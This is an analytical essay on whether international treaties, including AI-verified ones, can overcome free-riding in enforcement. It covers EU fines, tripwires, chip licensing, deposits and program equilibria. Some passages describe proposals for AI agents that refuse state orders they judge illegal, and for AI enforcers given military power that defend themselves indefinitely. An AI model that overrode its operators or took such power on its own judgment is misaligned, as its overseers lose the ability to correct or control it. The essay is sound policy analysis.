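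Germany had opposed leniency but soon needed it. Germany and France both exceeded the limit in 2002 and 2003. The European Commission, the Union's executive, recommended giving them formal notice to cut their deficits, the last step before sanctions. On 25 November 2003 the ministers failed to reach a majority for giving notice and suspended the procedure instead. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain opposed the suspension.

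The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Union's Court of Justice annulled the suspension because the rules gave ministers no such option. But the court would not treat their failure to reach a majority as a decision it could annul. It could require ministers to follow the procedure, but not to vote for a penalty.

After the euro's debt crisis, the Union reversed the voting rule. From December 2011, once ministers had found that a euro country had not done enough about its deficit, the Commission would recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of national income. The fine would stand unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. A country in Germany's position in 2003 would have needed a qualified majority to reject its fine, rather than just enough votes to block a majority in favour of punishment.

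The first real test came in 2016. Spain's deficit for 2015 was 5.1% of GDP, against a target of 4.2%, and Portugal's was 4.4%, though it had promised to get below 3%. In July the ministers found that neither country had taken effective action. A full fine would have been about €2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal.

The rules let the Commission reduce or cancel a fine if the country gave good reasons. Both countries asked it to, and the Commission recommended fines of zero, citing their economic difficulties and past reforms. Ministers let the recommendation stand in August. The reversed vote now favoured leniency, because a minister who wanted a fine above zero would have needed a qualified majority to change the recommendation.

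So the discretion had moved from the ministers to the Commission, which was no keener on fines. When asked that May why the Commission kept giving France more time, its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had answered "because it is France".

There were reasonable arguments against fining Spain and Portugal. A fine makes a deficit larger, and both countries had high unemployment after years of cuts. Portugal's deficit fell below 3% of GDP in 2016 and Spain's in 2018, so the procedure may have helped even without a fine, though economic growth also helped both countries. Ministers also knew that their own countries might face fines later.

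By the end of 2025, the European Union had never fined a country for its deficit, although it had fined governments for misreporting their figures. Spain had to pay about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had hidden health spending, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over misreported debts in Salzburg. A 2024 reform made the fines for deficits much smaller, at up to 0.05% of national income every six months, partly in the hope that the Union would be more willing to impose them.

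### Troops that an attack would have to hit

A government can also commit itself to respond by stationing its own soldiers where an invader would have to fight them. Such a force, called a tripwire, may be far too small to stop an invasion, but its soldiers' deaths are supposed to bring their country into the war without a vote by any council.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how a force too small to win can still deter an attack. The Western garrison in West Berlin was surrounded by Soviet and East German forces and could not have held the city for long. Schelling asked what so few troops could do, and answered: "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it nearly impossible for their governments not to retaliate. The Soviet Union could see this, so it had to treat an attack on Berlin as the start of a much larger war.

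Schelling argued that a promise to defend another country is doubtful because the state that made it may end up better off breaking it. The state can make its promise more believable by giving up easy ways of backing out beforehand. Its opponent then has the last chance to avoid a war.

In Thompson's game, the sanctioner lost 4 by ignoring a violation and 5 by punishing it against other states' opposition, so it did nothing. Suppose it has troops at the site of the attack, and that failing to respond to their deaths would damage its reputation and anger voters, a further loss of 2. It would now lose 6 by ignoring the attack and still only 5 by punishing it, so it punishes. The deaths themselves don't affect the choice, because the state suffers them either way.

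A tripwire therefore makes second-order free-riding harder, because a country whose soldiers have died can less easily leave the response to somebody else, and everyone knows in advance which country that will be. NATO has used this approach since 2017 by stationing multinational battlegroups in the Baltic states and Poland. An attack on Latvia would hit troops from Canada and about a dozen other countries, so several governments would be under pressure at once.

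But a government can still decide not to fight, and some have. After a bomb in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen in October 1983, the United States withdrew its force within months. In April 1994 Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium pulled out its contingent, and the Security Council voted to cut the UN force from about 2,500 to 270 as the genocide went on. These cases show that soldiers' deaths can push a government towards leaving as well as towards war. They don't refute Schelling, because neither country had a treaty obligation to fight there, or as much at stake as the United States had in Berlin.

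Public opinion may also be less dependable than the theory requires. In survey experiments with Americans, Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward found little sign that the deaths of troops in a tripwire deployment raised support for going to war (*The Tripwire Effect*, 2023).

Dan Reiter and Paul Poast object in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that a token force does little to deter an attacker that expects to seize what it wants before help arrives. The defenders would then have to choose between accepting the loss and fighting a destructive war to reverse it. Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, complained in 2022 that under NATO's plans her country would be wiped off the map before the allies came to liberate it. NATO has since planned for larger forces that could hold ground, but these are more expensive and leave more room for members to argue about who should provide them.

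Tripwires are harder to use in collective security than in an alliance. Allies usually know which border to guard, but members of a collective security treaty are guarding against one another and would have to put troops on many borders. Each member would prefer that others send the troops. The host country can also expel them. In May 1967 Egypt told a UN force to leave the Sinai, where it had separated Egyptian and Israeli troops for a decade. The force left, and war broke out in June.

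### What willing states still have to supply

Making the decision automatic ensures that the order to punish arrives on time, but it doesn't change the payoffs in the ten-state example. Each state still does better by staying out, so almost none has a reason to obey the order.

An automatic decision helps more when states would join if they expected the others to. In the version of the example where the sanction works only if all ten take part, a state may stay out because it doubts the others will join. A common order with a fixed date gives each state a reason to expect the others to take part, which Drezner thought was one way organisations help sanctions coalitions.

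Making a penalty hard to cancel can also backfire. A violator has a reason to comply only if it expects compliance to end the punishment. In the 1990s, Iraq had less reason to co-operate with inspectors once it believed that the United States would keep the sanctions whatever the inspectors found. Iran might reach the same conclusion, since any one of three Western governments can keep the restored sanctions in place indefinitely.

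The snapback did not address the other costs of punishment. Resolution 2231 set up no fund for countries that would lose trade by applying the restored sanctions. The harshest UN response a government risked by ignoring them was a critical report, and the panel that would have written it never met.

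## What could an AI-verified treaty enforce by machine?

The snapback reimposed sanctions on Iran without a vote, but governments still had to carry them out. Machines could in principle do some of that work. Most proposals for this concern treaties about AI, because an AI chip can be both what the treaty controls and the means of applying the penalty.

An "AI-verified treaty" can mean an agreement about AI that other countries can check, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. It can also mean an agreement on any subject, from nuclear tests to borders, that AI systems monitor or enforce. Methods for checking agreements about AI may not carry over to other subjects. For example, the record a chip keeps of its own computations doesn't show whether an army has crossed a border.

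### Which agreements can states check?

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined which AI agreements states could verify. They deliberately made the task hard by assuming, for example, that developers could spread training over many small data centres and that a treaty might have to cover even military uses of AI without exposing secrets.

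| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
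| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

For data centres, their method has four steps:

1. While a data centre trains or runs a model, its hardware issues cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what the data were without revealing them.
2. Later, the country under inspection sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together.
3. Software there confirms that the data match the codes, and tests whether the work kept to the rules.
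4. Only the result comes out.

The codes could come from security features that leading chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have, or from new devices attached to the network. Harack and colleagues think that hardware outside the chip might take only months to design and install, though they leave open how hard and expensive the network version would be at scale. New functions inside the chip would take years. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a government would have trouble proving that a rival had not hidden something inside.

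Weapons are the hardest case because they move around and armies will not let a rival study them. Even in data centres, some computing would escape verification. Harack and colleagues imagine a system that works perfectly but covers only 80% of a country's chips, and conclude that whether the other 20% matters is a political question. Their forecast depends on governments wanting verification enough to pay for it.

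Somebody must also be willing to ask for an inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties. They report that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspect's patron is a great power. For an AI treaty, they propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. The trigger would start an inspection but not impose a penalty.

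Machines already help monitor compliance with other treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency has cameras and seals at nuclear sites, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization has a network of 337 monitoring facilities. AI could take over more of the inspector's job. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that an AI agent might one day read a country's confidential computing records and pass on only its conclusion. A human inspector can't guarantee that, because they may remember other details from the records.

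### Four kinds of penalty

Engineers and lawyers have proposed several ways for a machine to carry out a penalty, or something close to one.

| Device | What triggers it | Effect on the violator | Who can stop it | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips | A licence runs out | Chips stop or work in a restricted mode | Whoever can sign a new licence | A design, with some parts in use |
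| Cloud cut-off | A provider closes an account | Loss of rented computing or AI models | The provider or its government | In use, on governments' orders |
| Forfeited deposit | A program receives proof of a breach | Loss of money | Whoever controls the program or the account | In use on blockchains, not in treaties |
| Treaty-following agents | An AI agent judges that an order would break the treaty | The agent refuses the order | The state that runs the agent | A proposal |

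### Chips that need a licence

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls everything going in or out. The second processor could block forbidden work, such as training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing. Such a rule prevents violations rather than punishing them, and it applies equally to every country's chips.

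To punish one country, a treaty would need to license chips. Each chip would run only while it held a current licence digitally signed by an authority. If the licence wasn't renewed, the chip would stop or switch to a restricted mode that allowed approved programs and small groups of chips, but not the large groups that advanced AI needs. Petrie and colleagues prefer expiring licences to shutdown orders because a chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block an order.

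The number of signatures on a licence determines who can punish. Suppose *n* governments hold keys and a licence needs *k* signatures. The chips stop when fewer than *k* governments sign, so at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them have to refuse. With five governments, the possibilities include these:

| Signatures needed | Governments that must refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Any one government can protect the violator |
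| 3 | 3 | A majority decides |
| 5 | 1 | Any one government can stop the chips |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the one-signature version as a safeguard against abuse, since all the major states would have to agree before anyone lost the use of their chips. But a violator that held a key could sign its own licence, and one without a key would need only one key holder to sign for it, much as it needs only one permanent member's veto to block action by the Security Council.

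If every signature were necessary, a single government could act alone, as with the snapback, but it could also blackmail the rest. Aarne and Petrie discuss this danger for software updates, which every chip would need to keep running. They suggest requiring all the main governments to approve new rules, but letting a majority, or even one of them, extend the old rules if talks broke down.

A licence also takes time to run out. If it lasted three months, Petrie and colleagues' example of an interval between updates, a violator might keep computing for most of that time. The League took less time than that to start its trade sanctions. A shorter licence would punish violators sooner, but it would put honest users at greater risk from any delay or quarrel among the governments that sign.

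If someone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the chip permanently. No government would have to act to impose this penalty. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the rest so that nobody could trigger it remotely. It protects the other controls, but it can't punish a country for anything except tampering.

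States could get around rules built into chips. A country that makes its own chips could gradually leave the system by producing ordinary ones. Worse, a country might find a flaw that freed its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign updates for everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one with built-in rules. If one side cheated on a verification-only agreement, the other could respond at once, whereas under built-in rules it would first have to free its own chips.

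Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their design could work, but in April 2025 it was still a proposal that needed years of development. Governments would also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. They calculate that a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices would have a 63% chance of being caught at that stage.

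### Cutting off rented computing

Many users of advanced AI rent computing power or reach a model over the internet. The company that runs the data centre can cut them off without touching their equipment, and its government can order it to do so.

In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company, which forced the company to disable them, according to an article in Persuasion. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government made the decision and the company carried it out, without a treaty or an automatic rule.

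Under a treaty, a finding of guilt could trigger companies in all the other member states to close the violator's cloud accounts. Each government could still override this by telling its own companies to ignore the finding. The penalty would also do little to the United States or China, which have their own large data centres. The location of the equipment matters too, because Harack and colleagues warn that a state leaving an agreement might seize any equipment on its territory.

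The power to cut a country off can also make it reluctant to join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, would attract members by offering them access to shared computing, which a treaty could then take away. Petrie and colleagues suggest giving weaker states access to a rival's model that the rival can't revoke, so that they need not fear exclusion, but then a treaty couldn't withdraw that access as a punishment.

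### Deposits that a program can seize

Each treaty member could put down a deposit before anyone breaks the rules, and a program could take a violator's deposit. This resembles pool punishment, except that the violator pays for its own penalty.

Deposits of this kind already work on Ethereum, a blockchain network. The operators who validate its transactions put up money, and the software destroys part of it if they sign contradictory records. No one has to judge the case, because any computer can compare the two signatures. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025) proposes a broader system in which code would carry out contracts between AI agents without a central authority, but ordinary legal remedies would remain available if a deal went wrong.

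A program can check few treaty violations on its own. Someone has to enter a report that troops have crossed a border, and a member may dispute that report, as Russia and China disputed whether anyone had validly triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. Verified data from AI chips might be easier to use, at least for enforcing a simple limit on computing.

The deposits would also have to be held where the violator couldn't recover them. But a country holding them might hesitate to give them up, as Belgium did with Russia's frozen reserves. No treaty appears to have deposits that a program can seize, and MIRI's summary of its draft agreement doesn't mention any.

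### AI agents that follow a treaty

An AI agent can carry out a complicated task on its own from instructions in ordinary language. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that states use agents that obey orders unless an order would break a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent would use some computing time to work out whether the action was legal, and it would refuse if it concluded that it wasn't.

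A state that tried to break the treaty would lose its AI agents' help with that act but face no further penalty. Maas and Olasunkanmi call this "self-executing" because no other country would have to do anything.

AI agents might also enforce a treaty against others. Maas and Olasunkanmi write that a treaty could require agents to act as well as restrict what they do, and they list mutual defence commitments under collective security agreements as one possible use. If AI agents ran a country's customs and bank transfers, they could hold back cargoes and payments to an aggressor once the treaty's conditions were met, without waiting for a minister's order. In 1935, this would have covered much of what Article 16 required League members to do immediately.

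The government that runs the agents could still replace them or change their instructions. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope their proposal would reduce the need for intrusive monitoring, but other countries would need a way to verify that a state was using treaty-following agents, and no others for the same work.

The proposal also assumes that an AI system can judge whether an action is legal, which *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies as a technical gap. Deciding whether a shipment contains banned chips is much easier than deciding whether an attack was self-defence. Maas and Olasunkanmi treat the technical, legal and political problems as unsolved, and leave agents run by private companies for later work. They mention Defense Llama, a military model that Scale AI has marketed as trained on material including the laws of war, but such training doesn't guarantee that a model will obey those laws.

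### What draft treaties leave to states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by MIRI, is one of the most detailed drafts. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is much better than humans at all intellectual tasks until it is safe to do so. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

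MIRI's *Summary* (2026) assigns enforcement to an Executive Council and a technical body under it. The council, made up at first of the United States and China, would decide by unanimous consent. The technical body could pause a training run that alarmed its staff, and a facility would have to shut down if inspectors couldn't verify what its chips were doing.

These penalties come closest to enforcement by machine, but people would still order them. Scher and colleagues want members to develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips, and would rely at first on inspectors with physical access.

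Everything beyond the monitored facilities would depend on states. A government would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. If the Council confirmed the violation, it could require closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities. Since the Council's decisions must be unanimous, either the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

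States would not need the Council's permission to act, however. If a state had credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, it could impose sanctions or, in an emergency or as a last resort, use force. The Council would review whether cyber and military action was necessary and proportionate.

The draft permits all this but doesn't require it. Members promise to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against countries outside the agreement that pursue superintelligence, so a member can keep that promise by doing nothing. Article 16 of the Covenant required more, at least on paper.

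A similar draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its council would have 15 members and take most decisions by majority. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto, so no single great power could block action against itself. *Article XII* forbids members to retaliate against a properly conducted Protective Action, which would lower the political cost of punishing in Thompson's game but not the material cost. *Article IX* leaves the punishment of individual researchers to an agency in each country.

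According to MIRI, watching countries outside the agreement would be expensive, especially at the start, and small countries might stay out to avoid sharing the bill. MIRI wants the United States, China and other large economies to do much of the early work, and wealthier members to help poorer ones with the costs. Its published summary doesn't describe any compensation for countries that lose trade by applying sanctions.

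Other drafts would set up new agencies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals from the campaign group PauseAI, from Tolga Bilge, and from Miotti and Wasil, whose UN treaty would create an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. Such an agency could decide, in place of states, who is guilty and perhaps whether to punish them. It would still need states to impose trade bans or use force, unless they gave it control of licences or money beforehand.

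### The position in December 2026

No binding treaty appears to have a mechanism for punishing states automatically. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026), a survey, describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to a 2024 LexBlog article, it needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

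*Governance by Design* (2026) points out that the convention creates obligations for states, not for AI agents or the platforms they run on, and that states carry these out through their own laws. States that join must also provide remedies themselves, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). The convention sets no limit on computing power that a chip could enforce.

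Agreements to restrict the most advanced AI are still proposals. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in November 2025 that governments lacked the political will for the agreement they proposed. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

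This is a call for an agreement, and it does not yet bind any government. If countries adopted the principle, they might find it hard to accept a penalty that an AI system imposes and no human can stop.

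## Does enforcement by machine end the free-riding?

A state free-rides on punishment by holding back its resources while others spend theirs. If its contribution to the punishment took effect automatically and the state could not stop it, the state would have nothing to hold back. The best argument that machines could end the free-riding comes from game theorists' results on what happens when players hand their decisions to a program before the game starts.

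### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a computer program that chooses whether to cooperate, and each program can read the other's text before deciding. Both players can then submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

If both players submit it, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. So neither gains by switching, even though they play only once and have no reputation to protect.

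Tennenholtz also proved a version for any number of players. The players all submit the same program, which contains an agreed action for each player and instructions for punishing each player. If one player's program differs, the others' programs hold that player to the worst result they can force. This can sustain, in a single round, much the same outcomes that the folk theorem allows in repeated games.

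Second-order free-riding disappears here because a player who wanted protection without having to punish would need to leave the punishment instructions out of their program. The other programs would then punish that player too, because the player's program would differ from theirs.

In the ten-state example, each government could submit a program that joins the sanction if all ten programs are identical and otherwise stays out. If all ten submit this program, each state gets 7. If one state submits something else, the other nine stay out, and that state gets 0 if it also stays out or −2 if it joins alone.

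The weakness of this rule is that a single refusal lets the aggressor escape sanctions entirely. Suppose instead that the programs joined if at least nine of the ten were identical. One state could then drop out and get 9 instead of 7. The other nine would get 6 each, and none of them would leave, because another departure would collapse the sanction and leave them with 0. A rule that tolerates more refusals therefore lets more states free-ride.

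Comparing texts is also fragile, since a stray space could end cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents' programs to see what they do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a program that defects unless it can prove, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of such a program cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's.

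Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and national constitutions among the devices that could play this role, provided each player can see how the others' devices work. Governments would usually see only part of how a rival's work. But in Duclaux and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs that could learn more about each other sustained more cooperation, so even incomplete verification might help.

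*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) uses the broader idea of a conditional commitment device, which may be a program, a contract or an agent. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. The flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than hiring the tough one, and if both spouses do it, they settle amicably. The devices are voluntary, so either spouse could also choose not to hire a lawyer.

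Each side's commitment depends on the other side's commitment, not on its action. Two shops cannot both keep a promise to charge $50 less than the other. If two governments each promise to match the other's sanctions, they may both impose sanctions or both impose none.

Kalai and colleagues leave open where such devices would come from, and whether the players could make them without an outside body. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out the actions they output. In the game, a player can't take back a submitted program. But a government whose program's output was to join a sanction would still control its ports, banks and army, and could ignore the program.

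### An enforcer with no trade to lose

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests how AI could close that gap. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Governments with different aims could agree on a compromise, build AI systems whose goal is to uphold it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Finnveden and colleagues think this could solve commitment problems, in which rivals fail to reach a deal because neither can trust the other to keep it.

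Finnveden and colleagues argue that enforcement by AI could last indefinitely. Computers can preserve the terms of an agreement without errors, and copies in many places would survive a local disaster. If an AI system's goals drifted as it learned, the institution enforcing the agreement could restart the original version to judge difficult cases, or let many copies vote. They think such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. One of their examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

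An enforcer of this kind would have no reason to free-ride, because it would have no exporters or voters to protect and the members would have given it what it needed in advance. It would resemble Hobbes's sovereign, except that its founders could set its goals.

Finnveden and colleagues mostly claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure that an advanced AI has the goals its designers intended. They expect agreement among the powers to be a much larger obstacle than the expense. They are also unsure whether hackers could do worldwide damage once one system held so much power.

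Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) applies the idea to a treaty between two countries with no dominant power above them. The countries would need a verifiable agreement that all their military and law-enforcement AI would follow the treaty. Such an agreement might be possible if researchers learned to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. But Harack and colleagues found verification hardest for AI-enabled weapons.

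Until somebody solves these problems, governments will keep control of the machines that enforce a treaty, so whether the machines reduce free-riding will depend on who can switch them off.

### Who can switch the penalty off?

Suppose the ten states set up a sanction that starts automatically after a violation and runs until somebody stops it. As before, each state loses 3 from its share of the sanction, and that share adds 1 to the security of each of the ten.

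| Who can stop the penalty | What a state compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each state, for its own share | 7 if it leaves its share on, 9 if it alone switches it off | All switch off and get 0 |
| Only the ten jointly | 7 with the penalty on, 0 with it off | The penalty stays on |
| Only the ten jointly, once each share adds just 0.2 | −1 with the penalty on, 0 with it off | All agree to cancel |

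A state that can switch off its own share saves 3 and loses 1 by doing so. It ends up 2 better off whatever the others do, so all ten switch off their shares and the dilemma is unchanged.

The machine ends the free-riding when only a joint decision can stop the penalty, because a state then can't drop its own share and still benefit from the others'. It has to choose between 7 with the penalty on and 0 with it off, so it leaves the penalty on.

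The last row describes a violation that nobody can undo, such as a completed conquest. All ten shares together are now worth only 2 to each state, but each state loses 3 by carrying out its own, so all ten agree to cancel. This is renegotiation rather than free-riding, because no state is leaving a worthwhile job to the others.

More generally, let *b* be what one share adds to each state's security. A state punishes alone if *b* is more than 3. The ten together gain from punishing if 10 × *b* is more than 3, or *b* is more than 0.3. Free-riding is a problem when *b* is between 0.3 and 3, and a joint override solves it in that range. Below 0.3, the members would want to stop even if every state contributed its full share.

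A violator might exploit this by acting quickly and waiting for the members to lose interest. In response, the treaty could set a minimum term, such as two years, during which even a joint decision couldn't stop the penalty. If *b* fell to 0.2 at once, each state would be 1 worse off than if the members could cancel the penalty. Members might accept that risk in advance if the threat prevented attacks that would harm them more, but they would regret the rule whenever it failed to deter an attack.

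An individual override is a little better than no machine. A government has to drop its share openly, and it will leave its share on if the criticism would lower its payoff by more than 2. In Thompson's game, punishing harms a state politically, partly because others suspect it of acting for selfish reasons. An automatic penalty would shift some of that harm to the states that stop it, though this might not work in a country where voters want the trade back.

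Whether machine enforcement ends free-riding depends on who can stop the machine in practice. Even if a treaty requires a joint decision to stop enforcement, a state that runs the software inside its own customs service can act alone, because a minister can order an official to turn it off.

The treaty could treat switching off as a violation, as in Tennenholtz's game. If a state that disabled its share automatically lost something worth more than 2, such as its licences for AI chips, it would do better to leave the share on. But this protects the treaty only against states that act alone. If several programs differ in Tennenholtz's game, the remaining ones punish only the first on the list, and his proof doesn't cover players who deviate together. Five governments that disabled their shares on the same day might also disable the equipment meant to punish them.

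### Deposits

The override matters less when the penalty is a forfeited deposit. Members have little reason to use it, because the violator pays the whole penalty and nobody else loses trade or soldiers.

The deposit must exceed what the violator expects to gain. If the system catches every violation, a state that would gain 20 must deposit more than 20. If the system misses one violation in five, the deposit must be more than 25. The members would have to set these amounts before knowing which states might be tempted, so peaceful states would have to tie up money too, though they could earn interest on it to reduce the burden.

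For a small breach, such as running more computing than the treaty allows for a few weeks, a deposit of this size seems possible. Setting a deposit that would deter conquest is much harder. Russia stayed in Ukraine even after foreign governments froze roughly $300 billion of its reserves in 2022. This is an imperfect test, because Russia had not pledged the money in advance and could still hope to get it back. But it suggests how large a deposit against war might have to be, and few governments would hand over that much.

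A deposit also stops deterring once the violator has lost it, so the treaty could make the violator forfeit it in instalments rather than all at once. Suppose a state has deposited 24 and loses 2 for every month that it occupies its neighbour's territory. If it withdraws after three months, it gets 18 back, so it still has a reason to leave. An aggressor that expected to keep its conquest for good would still compare its gain with the full 24.

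The members would need to decide who receives the forfeited money. If they shared it among themselves, none would want to renegotiate, but each would have a reason to support a false accusation. In an experiment described earlier, rewarding punishers undermined cooperation. Giving the money to the victim seems safer, though the victim might exaggerate.

States would also have to keep the violator from recovering its deposit. Reinsberg (2020), in *Fully-automated liberalism?*, explored whether blockchain technology could help states cooperate without a world government. *Smart treaties* (2025) examined how countries would set up such contracts and concluded that their potential to bind states is "far more limited than recently suggested". A blockchain can hold only what states put on it, which cannot include territory or armies.

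### What the members would still pay

Most penalties would still hurt the states that impose them. An exporter loses its customer whether a minister or a program closes the border.

A joint override makes that loss worth bearing for the average state, but not necessarily for the state that trades most with the violator. Suppose one of the ten loses 12 instead of 3. It ends with −2 while the penalty runs, so it would vote to cancel and might try to sabotage the system. The other nine end with 7 each. If each of them paid it 0.25, it would receive 2.25 and end with 0.25, slightly better off than without the penalty. A program could make these payments from a fund that the members had filled in advance, using customs records to estimate the losses. That would avoid a quarrel like the League's over compensation in October 1935, because the members would argue about the formula before anybody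 knew which state would need the money.

Retaliation is harder to insure against. A violator may cut off a neighbour's gas, attack its computers or shell its towns, and some members are much easier to reach than others. Automatic penalties offer some protection, because an aggressor gains little by threatening a government that can't stop them. This applies Schelling's argument about giving up ways of backing out to a whole treaty. But automatic penalties don't protect a state from revenge, and if members can vote to cancel a penalty, the aggressor can still threaten them one by one to win their votes.

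The countries that host the equipment or hold the deposits would be especially exposed. If several countries hosted copies of the system, an attacker would have no single target. Members could also promise at the start to share the host's losses. Belgium sought such a guarantee over Russia's reserves and did not get it.

Someone also has to pay for the machinery in years without a violation. Harack and colleagues expect some AI agreements to require major investments in building and installing verification equipment. Suppose the running costs are 5 a year, or 0.5 for each of the ten states. A state that stops paying saves 0.5 and is still protected as long as the others cover its share.

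The system could suspend members that fall behind on their payments, just as the punishment funds fined people who didn't pay in. Or the members could endow it once. At a return of 4% a year, a fund of 125 would cover the running costs permanently, and each state would pay 12.5 at the start. Finnveden and colleagues similarly regard central enforcement of international agreements as largely a fixed cost. An endowment would prevent free-riding on the annual bill, but governments would find the larger initial sum harder to raise.

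### Violators with other suppliers

Machines can only withhold what the members control. In 1935, American companies could have replaced any oil that the League's members refused to sell. Similarly, a country with its own supply of chips could ignore an expired licence.

For AI, MIRI replies that very few companies can make advanced chips. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that etch the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and its close allies all joined, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce up-to-date chips. The chips it already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

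This is a good answer for countries outside such a coalition, but it doesn't help if the violator is one of the countries that make the coalition strong. If China or the United States left, it would take chips, factories and researchers with it. Outsiders could also learn to train powerful models with less computing power, though MIRI expects that a country with few chips would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage this way.

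The argument is specific to AI chips, because few other goods have such a narrow supply chain. Members of a collective security treaty who tried to stop an invasion by cutting off oil, grain or steel would have to deal with many more sellers, each with a reason to stay outside the treaty.

### False alarms

A real detection system would produce false alarms. Harack and colleagues note that all verification tools are imperfect, which is one reason to combine several of them.

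Suppose the treaty has eleven members and the system checks each one once a day. If it wrongly reports a violation once in 10,000 checks, it will raise a false alarm about every two and a half years. If a real violation happens once in twenty years, there will be about eight false alarms for each real violation. Members would soon demand an override, and after a few false alarms they might use it to stop enforcement against a real violation.

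They could require two separate systems to agree before a penalty starts. If the systems' errors were independent, a joint false alarm would happen about once in 25,000 years. But both might misread the same unusual event or rely on the same faulty sensor. The rule would also miss more violations. If each system independently caught 95% of them, the two would agree on about 90%.

It may be better to begin with penalties that the members can reverse. The system could freeze a deposit for a month before forfeiting it, or put chips into a restricted mode before shutting them down. The full penalty would follow unless the members jointly decided to cancel it during that time. This is close to the snapback's thirty days, except that the machine would also carry out the penalty. The delay would give an accused state time to show that the alarm was false, but a guilty state could use it to lobby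 for votes.

The number of votes needed to cancel sanctions matters as much as the number of signatures did for chip licences. If cancelling them took eight of the ten votes, no single government could save a guilty ally or keep an innocent state under sanctions. But a great power might refuse to join a system that could punish it without its consent.

### Who would join?

So far, all the states have already belonged to the treaty. But a state that expects certain punishment may decide not to join.

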